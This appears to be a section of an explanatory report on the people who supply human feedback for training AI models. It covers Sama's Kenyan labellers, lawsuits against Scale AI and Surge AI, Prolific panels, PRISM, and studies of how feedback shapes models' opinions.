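Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on whether they met their targets for accuracy and speed. Senior staff who checked their work could take home up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama said that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax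 and declined to say which jobs paid the most. In the same months, Anthropic was paying people in the United States at least $15 an hour to provoke its models into producing harmful text.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered benefits, infrastructure, quality checkers and team leaders.

Sama and its employees also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves about two to four minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

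The value of the contracts provides a rough check on these figures. OpenAI said they were worth about $150,000 in the end, which at $12.50 an hour buys 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages per shift, workers would have produced about 93,000 labels, compared with 200,000 at 150 per shift. Sama's figure fits better with the "tens of thousands" of passages that OpenAI sent. The employees' figures could still be right if several people read each passage or if workers often missed their targets.

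All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read. They could see counsellors, but said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to work faster. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, which Sama denied. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty. The interviews show that OpenAI's understanding of the safeguards differed from what some workers experienced, but four are too few to establish how common the harm was among three dozen people.

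Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees said their managers gave another reason, a TIME article that month about Sama's content moderators for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. When managers said they wanted to spare staff from such material, workers answered that the work was how they provided for their families.

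### A survey of workers in the United States

Low pay and weak support also affect data workers in richer countries, according to the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. For the study, the union's branch for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. The union multiplies these figures and assumes 52 weeks of work to get annual earnings of $22,620, but the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median worker's income. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food or health care, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

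Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours makes $435 a week. Adding three unpaid hours lowers the rate to $13.59, and adding eight lowers it to $11.76. As on MTurk, counting waiting time can substantially lower the hourly wage.

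Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some vendors give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the respondents who received these estimates said they were often too short for accurate work. The union also lists unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work as problems.

Researchers have no register of data workers from which to draw a random sample. The survey reached people whom a union and an advocacy group could contact, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer.

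The survey is therefore good evidence that these conditions exist in the United States. About 40 respondents relied on public assistance, regardless of how the union found them. The survey is much weaker evidence of how many data workers are in the same position. It also covers work other than chatbot rating, such as judging Google's search results, which one of the quoted workers does, so $15 isn't necessarily the going rate for preference comparisons.

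The union goes further and argues that AI companies are driving a race to the bottom in both rich and poor countries. A single survey can't show whether pay is falling. The survey's median wage is more than seven times the highest take-home pay Perrigo found among Sama's labellers, although that comparison ignores taxes and the cost of living.

### Control from sign-up to removal

Sama's labellers worked shifts under managers, whereas vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI direct people through websites. Much of what the public knows about this control comes from lawsuits, and the following claims about the two companies are allegations by workers and their lawyers.

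Surge's applicants take tests on its worker site, DataAnnotation, before their first paid task. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, Surge then requires unpaid time for training and learning each project. The firm makes the same claim about Scale. If someone spends two unpaid hours learning a project and then works on it for eight hours at $25 an hour, they effectively earn $20 an hour. Short projects lower the rate further because workers must learn new instructions more often.

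Workers also have to trust the companies that hire them with personal information. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback on AI models. In the Wall Street Journal article *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class actions against the company in the weeks after a data breach. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Bindley doesn't link its contractors to a particular model.

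A time limit can matter more than the advertised hourly rate. Steve McKinney, who worked for Scale's Outlier site, alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to reduce or deny pay on projects that ran over their limits (*AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). For example, a careful rater might need 45 minutes for a task that pays $30 an hour and has a 30-minute limit. The rater would earn $15 for the task, which works out to $20 an hour, if pay stopped at the limit, and nothing if the software withheld the whole payment.

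Like Anthropic's piece rates, such limits give raters a reason to check less. The developer can't tell a hurried choice from a careful one unless it also collects timings or explanations.

Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page about its cases, says workers described an automated system that controlled their tasks and income, with no way to challenge its decisions. MTurk workers had a similar problem with rejections, but they could see which requester had rejected their work. Raters who don't know how a vendor calculates their scores can't tell whether a low score reflects careless work or honest disagreement with other raters.

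Confidentiality makes it harder for raters to complain. The suit against Surge alleges that workers have little or no control over which client they work for, and Surge doesn't put its own name on DataAnnotation's site. A rater who doesn't know who the client is can't complain to it. The Communications Workers of America say that data workers who want to organize risk breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

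Vendors can also control raters by removing them, and they can do this without a formal dismissal by no longer offering them tasks. Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Scale's workers were more likely to lose their positions if they refused demands for unpaid work or raised concerns about pay and conditions.

Employees can face the same threat. In early 2026, Sama workers who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses told two Swedish newspapers that they had to watch people undressing or having sex. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," one said, according to NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users*.

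### California's test for employees

California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, rest breaks and reimbursement for business expenses. The central claim in suits against both Scale and Surge is misclassification, which means treating someone as a contractor when the law would count them as an employee.

State law presumes that a worker is an employee. Under what lawyers call the ABC test, the hiring company has to prove three things to overcome that presumption:

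- (A) the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work;
- (B) the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- (C) the worker customarily runs an independent trade or occupation.

Failing on any one of them is enough to make the worker an employee.

Condition B looks like the hardest for a managed vendor to meet. A newspaper can hire a roofer as a contractor because repairing roofs isn't its business, but it would struggle to say the same about reporting. Surge and Scale sell the comparisons and written answers that their raters produce. A vendor might argue that its main business is software that connects clients with freelancers, much as Amazon described MTurk as only a venue, but that argument is weaker for a company that recruits and tests the workers, checks their answers and sells the results.

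The evidence on condition A is more mixed. Raters can often choose when and how much to work, which suggests independence. But the complaint against Surge alleges that they have little or no say over which projects they receive, their pay or their deadlines. A court would have to weigh any such control against raters' freedom to choose their hours.

Whether condition C is met depends on the worker. A lawyer with a private practice who reviews legal answers in the evening has a better claim to an independent trade than someone whose whole income comes from DataAnnotation. Because Surge has to meet all three conditions, even the lawyer could count as an employee if it failed condition B.

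Clarkson, the law firm representing the plaintiffs in both misclassification suits, calls the legal precedent settled, though it has an interest in that view. Another law firm, King & Siegel, describes the Scale case as a test of whether California's protections apply equally to AI data work in its article *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

A win in California would also leave out many raters. The state's labour law covers work done there, though Clarkson Law Firm says people elsewhere may have claims if they worked for a company headquartered in the state. Raters in Kenya or the Philippines would probably have to rely on their own countries' laws.

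### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Clarkson filed McKinney's case against Scale in a San Francisco court in December 2024, accusing the company of intentionally misclassifying workers and failing to pay the minimum wage, overtime and training time. Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel. That is about 1.4% of Scale's reported 2024 revenue.

The settlement ends the dispute over whether Outlier's workers were employees but doesn't decide the question, so it gives other raters no ruling to use against other vendors. The $12.5 million doesn't measure how much pay the workers lost, since both sides had reasons to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would receive $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

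*Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, an article on ClassAction.org, reports that six contractors filed a separate suit against Scale in January 2025. They said they had suffered severe psychological harm from "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" material on Outlier. Their claims resemble those of Sama's labellers, although they were training AI as contractors through a website.

The suit against Surge followed on 20 May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports. It makes much the same claims as McKinney's case and names Meta and OpenAI among Surge's clients. A complaint doesn't prove the working conditions or the client list, though OpenAI's WebGPT paper had already confirmed that Surge worked for OpenAI in 2021. Clarkson's summary of its AI cases doesn't report a ruling or settlement with Surge, but it doesn't mention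 Scale's settlement either, so the omission is weak evidence of the case's status.

One of Clarkson's statements about Surge is hard to believe. It says that tens of thousands of Californians depend on this work as their primary source of income. Take 20,000 people working 29 hours a week, the median in the union's survey, at DataAnnotation's advertised minimum of $25:

$$20{,}000 \times 29 \times 52 \times \$25 \approx \$754 \text{ million a year}$$

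That's well over half of Surge's reported 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion, and it doesn't include pay for anyone outside California. Far fewer people probably depend on Surge, or they earn much less than the advertised rate. This doesn't affect the legal argument, because the ABC test applies to part-time workers too.

### What employment gave Sama's workers

Sama's workers in Nairobi already had the employee status that the California plaintiffs want. They had salaries, at least a formal right to counselling, and protection under Kenya's redundancy rules. They still took home very little, and their jobs depended on contracts that a client could end.

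Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop doing language and content-moderation work and concentrate on labelling images and video. Meta remained a major client. On 16 April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a large contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to reconsider, and offered the workers counselling and help with the transition.

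Meta ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers reported on the smart-glasses videos. It said Sama hadn't met its standards, and Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure. The timing gives reason to suspect a connection with the workers' disclosures but doesn't prove one.

Sama defended its pay by saying that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Four times the receptionist's minimum of $1.52 would be $6.08 an hour, well above $3.74, the top of the range Sama gave for its OpenAI project. Kenya sets different minimums for different jobs, so Sama may have used a lower one, or it may have been describing other work.

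*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, but it had also lost the Meta contract that supported a large share of its Nairobi workforce.

Former Facebook moderators, not the workers who labelled text for OpenAI, brought the long-running Kenyan lawsuits. About 200 of these moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, the Associated Press reported in April. Sama's last Facebook moderation contract was worth only $3.9 million, so the company probably couldn't have paid more than a small part of that sum even before it began to liquidate. It therefore matters more whether workers can recover money from Meta. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes three cases against Meta that were still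 under way in March 2026, including one brought by Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator.

The liquidation shows a weakness of outsourcing that employment law doesn't fix. A worker may have a valid claim against the employer named on the payslip, but the employer's client has most of the money and much of the control.

### Why people take the work

Some jobs in this industry pay far more than Sama did, but the available hourly figures measure different things, so they can't all be compared directly.

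| Work | Source of the figure | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling text for OpenAI in Kenya, 2021 to 2022 | Payslips and workers, after tax (Perrigo) | 1.32 to 2 |
| The same work | Sama, after tax (Perrigo) | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Prolific studies | The platform's minimum for clients | At least 8 |
| Data work in the United States | Survey median (Communications Workers of America) | 15 |
| DataAnnotation, 2026 | Advertisement | At least 25 |
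| Outlier | Promised rate, according to the suit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly) | 25 to 40 |

The highest rates are those promised in recruitment. They may be accurate for time spent on approved tasks but overstate hourly earnings when training and waiting are counted as work. Even so, if a quarter of a rater's working week were unpaid and the rest paid $25 an hour, the rater would average $18.75 an hour, more than the survey median.

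Flexibility also has benefits. The union's own study includes a section on workers who value flexible and accessible work. Someone who is ill, cares for a relative or has another job may be unable to work fixed shifts, and may prefer uncertain hours at home to a steadier job elsewhere. Many people do this work only occasionally. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey thought their pay was fair, which suggests contract work can satisfy people when the client pays by the hour and answers their questions.

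Employee status wouldn't necessarily end this flexibility, since an employer can let staff choose their hours, but it would change the vendor's costs. At present a vendor can sign up far more people than it needs, because a contractor waiting for a task costs it almost nothing. If it had to pay for training and waiting, it would have a reason to keep a smaller group and give each person more regular work. People who depend on rating for a living would probably gain, while some who do a few hours a month might lose access. A smaller group would also mean fewer people making the judgements that train the models.

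## Prolific and the attempt to choose raters by who they are, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta chose raters mainly for the quality of their work and learned their ages or nationalities afterwards, if at all. A research panel lets a client select raters by such traits from the start, because members record their age, sex, country and many other details before a study opens.

In Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research*, Prolific's co-founder Phelim Bradley says the company wanted to help researchers recruit participants from outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which often supplied all their participants. Developers of language models face the same problem when they choose raters.

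### How a panel fills its places

A client can filter members by trait and can also set quotas, which cap the number of places for each group. In a census-matched sample, the quotas are proportional to each group's share of the population.

Prolific offers these samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 300 participants. Its standard version combines five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which makes 50 subgroups. A client can replace ethnicity with political affiliation. Within each subgroup, places go mainly to whoever takes them first, though Prolific says it also has systems for spreading studies fairly across its members. The quotas prevent the most active members from changing the balance of ages or ethnicities, but they may still take more of the places within each subgroup.

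Small groups are a problem too. A subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the population should get 0.6 of a place in a sample of 300. Prolific gives it one place, about 1.7 times its proper weight, and that one person's opinions represent the whole subgroup.

Everyone in the sample is a Prolific user, which leaves out people who are offline or never join panels. The standard quotas don't cover education or income, although Prolific plans to add education and socio-economic status. The oldest bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties could fill it without anyone aged 80 taking part. Matching a few traits doesn't guarantee a match on others. Census-matched Americans on Prolific resemble the general population in many of their beliefs, but differ greatly in social media use and knowledge of online security.

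OpenAI said it couldn't legally hire InstructGPT's contractors by demographic group. Panels routinely select research participants this way, but it isn't clear that a developer could do the same for long-term training work.

### DeepMind's British raters

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran two projects in 2022 with participants from the United Kingdom. The papers on both projects say only that DeepMind recruited the participants through "an online crowd-sourcing platform". Prolific fits that description, but other companies do too, so neither project is evidence of Prolific's role.

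The first project produced Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web and show raters its evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. A participant saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and said whether Sparrow had. In a separate task, participants picked the best of several replies.

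DeepMind trained one reward model on the rule judgements and others on the preferences. It put their scores on a common scale and combined them:

$$R = r_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}$$

Here n is the number of rules, and the penalties discouraged long or badly formatted replies. Anthropic had asked its workers to pick the more harmful reply without defining harm, whereas DeepMind's method could show which rule a model was breaking. Participants got the finished Sparrow to break the rule they were testing in 8% of conversations.

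The method also gave raters less say over values. DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, drawing on existing research and an in-house legal expert. Raters judged whether Sparrow had claimed to have feelings, but not whether a chatbot should be allowed to. They still disagreed about subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions. When choosing the best of three replies, two raters agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

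DeepMind accepted only native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, and used ratings only from participants who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. About a third of the participants had a postgraduate degree, 81% were white, and 12% were 55 or older. This selection probably helped with reading and checking evidence, but it made the group less like the British public.

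The second project dealt with disagreement directly. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in 746 small groups, paid them an average of £15 an hour, and used new people for every session, whereas Anthropic's select group had about 30 members who came back week after week.

Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted statements that the group might accept, and participants rated each one for quality and for how much they agreed with it. The reward model took a person's own opinion and the statement as input, so it could predict different scores for people with different views. By contrast, the reward models for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant gave an answer the same score regardless of who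 was reading it.

The researchers then had to combine the predictions for the whole group. They used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this formula, u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α sets how much weight unhappy members receive. When α is 0, the result is the average. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person. Suppose three people would give one statement scores of 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. Ranking by average puts the first statement ahead, 5 to 4.67, even though one person strongly rejects it. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 4 to 1.

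In DeepMind's experiments, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. That may reflect the questions and candidate statements more than the formulas, because the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke extremist views. People preferred the model's statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, so the statements weren't bland text that anyone would accept.

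In a paper on whose values RLHF reflects, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that individual raters needn't be balanced, because balance can come from the interplay of distinct perspectives. Bakker and colleagues' method provides a mechanism for this interplay by predicting each person's reaction separately, whereas simply adding more varied people to an ordinary comparison dataset does not.

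After recruiting widely, researchers also have to decide whose answers to count. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped the ratings of anyone whose two sets differed too much, which removed about a third of the people. Inconsistent ratings can indicate random clicking, but people who are unsure may also change their minds, and the filter would give them less influence.

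### PRISM's 1,500 participants

Prolific's best-documented contribution to research on human feedback is the dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants on Prolific, born in 75 countries and living in 38. These included census-matched samples of at least 300 people each from the UK and the US. Prolific's members outside those two countries were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 separate studies for other countries, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar share.

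Participants first filled in a survey about their background, beliefs and wishes for AI models. The researchers linked the survey to each participant's later ratings under a pseudonymous ID. Participants held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

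Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what made a good answer, whereas OpenAI had trained its raters to share the researchers' standards. Participants rated 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, and gave 68,371 scores in 8,011 conversations.

The work was spread unusually evenly. Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to the conversations, averaging 5.7 each with a standard deviation of 1.0. The effective number of raters, which corrects a head count for uneven activity, is

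$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}396}{1 + (1.0/5.7)^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

For Anthropic's early data the corresponding figure was at most about 31. PRISM was also cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled roughly £15,000 before fees, against an estimated $25 million for Llama 2's comparisons. PRISM is far smaller, and its answers were limited to about 50 words, but its low cost suggests that money isn't what stops developers from consulting a wider range of people.

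In the survey, participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, and those ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. These stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers, so a developer that relies on a survey of principles may build a different model from one that relies on comparisons, even if both consult the same people.

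#### What changed with the sample

People's backgrounds affected what they asked about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed between people who had asked essentially the same question.

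The ranking of the models also changed with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven higher in Africa. Chance probably explains part of this. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the ten leading models were nearly tied, so small groups can't rank them reliably.

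Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation to see how much the choice of raters matters. They drew a group of participants, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how satisfied everyone else would be if they had to use it. They repeated this with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They considered one way of drawing groups better than another if, at every level of satisfaction, it was at least as likely to select a model that exceeded that level.

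Larger groups chose better than smaller ones. In the US sample, a group of men chose worse for the population as a whole than a mixed group of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average than representative groups of 100, but worse for people who weren't white. This may be because white people make up most of the US sample, so an all-white group measures the majority's taste with less noise.

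In the US sample, the most popular model received the highest rating in 45% of the opening comparisons in which it appeared. That is well above the 25% expected by chance among four models, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

Kirk and colleagues studied the choice among finished models and didn't train a new model on each group's ratings, so the results don't show how much a reward model would change. Some of the differences between models also had little to do with values. Participants gave lower scores to models that refused to answer, and liked answers that were longer or ended with a question.

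PRISM's sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. The groups meant to match the census didn't perfectly match recent census data. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people who give feedback don't usually share in the models' profits.

### Asking for principles instead of ratings

PRISM's participants also wrote short instructions for an ideal AI model. Anthropic had already worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to collect principles from the public and train a model on them in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey compared public views with the company's written rules for its models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is closer to PRISM because it consists of people's choices between answers.

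When members of the public compare answers, they decide individual cases, and a developer can only infer their reasons. Writing principles lets them give those reasons, but a model or a company then decides how to apply the principles. Kirk and colleagues add that groups who discuss a question together may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time.

### What Prolific supplies to AI developers

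Prolific raised £25 million in July 2023, partly to expand its services for AI, according to Bdaily's *London based AI training specialist strengthens US presence via £25m funding* (2023). It now sells preference comparisons, demonstrations and data for reward models. In *Your research partner for AI’s hardest questions*, Prolific says that teams building leading models use it to collect data for RLHF, but doesn't name them.

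Jemma White, Prolific's chief operating officer, says in an interview with Asplund (*Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*) that leading laboratories have used Prolific for more than four years for red-teaming, safety evaluations and fine-tuning. She says even laboratories with their own raters come to Prolific for a second opinion or for groups of people they can't find internally. This is a plausible role for a panel, and it would make Prolific a supplement to other suppliers rather than the main source of a model's training data.

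The evidence for particular projects varies considerably.

| Project | Who names Prolific | What participants contributed |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The researchers | Ratings of 21 existing models |
| HUMAINE, a comparison of models | Prolific, which runs it | Comparisons for evaluation |
| Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro | Prolific | Data of an unspecified kind |
| Multimodal models from Ai2, a research institute | Prolific | Human data of an unspecified kind |
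| Unnamed leading models | Prolific | Red-teaming, evaluation and some training data |

The Gemini entry comes from Prolific's *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI*, which lists Google's safety report under "Peer-reviewed research using data from Prolific". That report describes tests of the model, so its inclusion doesn't show that Prolific's members helped to train Gemini. Prolific's *Training data from verified domain experts* displays the logos of Google, Hugging Face and Inflection but doesn't specify what each company bought. Prolific also claims there that it cut Ai2's data collection from weeks to hours. This is the most specific link to model development, but it is a vendor's claim.

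Prolific's own evaluation project, HUMAINE, is much larger than PRISM. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the project collected more than 100,000 comparisons of 29 models from nearly 27,000 people and found that preferences varied between demographic groups. Developers could use such results to choose between versions of a model, even without training on them.

#### From panel to managed vendor

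Prolific has also begun to resemble its competitors. In *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, it offers to recruit, train and check participants to a client's standards, much as Surge AI does. White says that more than 5,000 of about 200,000 active participants had qualified for AI tasks through Prolific's own training. A client that uses only those people draws on around 2.5% of the panel, and they may differ from the rest in education or familiarity with AI. The client can set quotas within this smaller group, but quotas won't remove the effects of the training or of who chose to take it.

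White also says Prolific never turns to cheaper labour markets to fill studies. That policy may protect pay, but it can leave clients with fewer participants from poorer countries. Prolific now advertises more than 300,000 participants in at least 38 countries, which still leaves out most of the world's countries.

Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates that Prolific's annualized revenue reached about $350 million in April 2026. White warns that revenue figures in this industry often include money that vendors pass on to participants. Sacra says participants receive about 70% of what clients pay, so if the estimate includes their share, Prolific keeps roughly $105 million. The estimate doesn't separate AI work from academic or market research.

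Selecting people by their traits is useful only if those people do the work themselves. Prolific checks identity documents and looks for AI agents that answer in a participant's place. Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises clients credits worth double the cost of any submission that Prolific's bot check flags as non-human. The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it doesn't cover agents that the check misses.

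Prolific's participants also worry that AI imitations built from their own data could replace them. *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism*, a Prolific press release of November 2026, reports a survey of 3,046 members in 15 countries. Seventy-two percent expected synthetic data to reduce the number of studies open to people, and 74% were uncomfortable with the idea of a "digital twin" made from their personal data. About half would still consider allowing one under the right conditions, and 74% wanted at least half of any revenue it earned. Both Prolific and its participants have a financial interest in studies continuing to use people.

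## What raters' backgrounds, instructions and averaging do to a model

Recruiting a more varied panel makes a difference only if raters' backgrounds affect the finished model. A model's politics or vocabulary may reflect those backgrounds, but they could also come from what the developer told raters to reward, how training combined the raters' choices, or what the model had already learned from its original text, in the stage called pretraining.

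### Political opinions with and without feedback

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers given by the US public and by 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income and politics.

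Most questions had ordered options, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers scored a near miss higher than an opposite answer. For a question with N options, the score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

where W is the average number of steps that answers have to move to turn one spread into the other. Suppose 60% of a group answer "a great deal" and 40% answer "a fair amount", the next of four options. A model that always gives the first answer is one step away from 40% of the group, so W is 0.4 and the score is 0.87. The model loses points even though it always agrees with the majority.

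The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model without human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
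| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Davinci's answers matched those of liberals and conservatives almost equally well. With text-davinci-003, the match was 0.038 closer for liberals, about a ninth of a step on a four-option question. The order of the income groups also reversed.

In the table, text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group, though its similarity to liberals fell least. People often misread these results as showing that feedback moved the model towards liberals. The newer model was further from every group mainly because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real liberals were divided. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. On religion, however, the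 same model's answers leaned conservative.

It's unclear whether this came from the raters. The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models were liberal, well-educated and well-off. Santurkar and colleagues note that this fits the published backgrounds of InstructGPT's raters, but they warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated its commercial models. The fit is also loose, because although InstructGPT's raters were highly educated, OpenAI's survey didn't cover their politics or income, and only 17% of those who answered were American.

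A shortage of older raters can't fully explain why Americans over 65 were among the groups that the models matched worst. None of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were 65 or older, but the models without any human feedback also matched this group worse than most.

AI21's feedback-trained model, like the models without feedback, was closest to moderates and people on low incomes. Training on human feedback therefore doesn't always produce the pattern found in OpenAI's models, but too little has been published about the two companies' models to say what made the difference.

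The researchers also told models to answer as a member of a particular group. This brought most models somewhat closer to that group but didn't remove the gaps between groups. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same leanings appear when a model writes freely.

### The same shift without human raters

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made a similar comparison between countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, using 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered.

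Meta's Llama 2 was slightly closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before this training, and closer to American opinion afterwards. The figures show, in percentage points, how much closer the model was to American opinion than to opinion in each of the other countries.

| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Shift towards the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
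| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The balance between the United States and Germany or Australia didn't change significantly. The other three chatbots that Ryan and colleagues tested, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, showed similar trends. Their developers had trained them on comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than people, so a shift towards American opinion doesn't require human raters at that stage. People's choices could still have affected these chatbots indirectly, because OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4.

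A test of English dialects helps show when in training one such change happened. The researchers gave models transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words. Mistral, a French company's base model, guessed about 8% of the words correctly, whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. To make Zephyr, developers first trained Mistral on example conversations, 99.9% of them in English. Accuracy then rose by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Later training on comparisons between answers made much less difference, so the gap between dialects came mainly from the example conversations.

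Even a clear bias in a reward model may not reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model used to train Starling score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They then ranked the countries by score. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, this ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the poll's, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Starling ranked countries much as the original Mistral model did. The researchers conclude that pretraining determined Starling's ranking, because training on comparisons hardly covered such questions.

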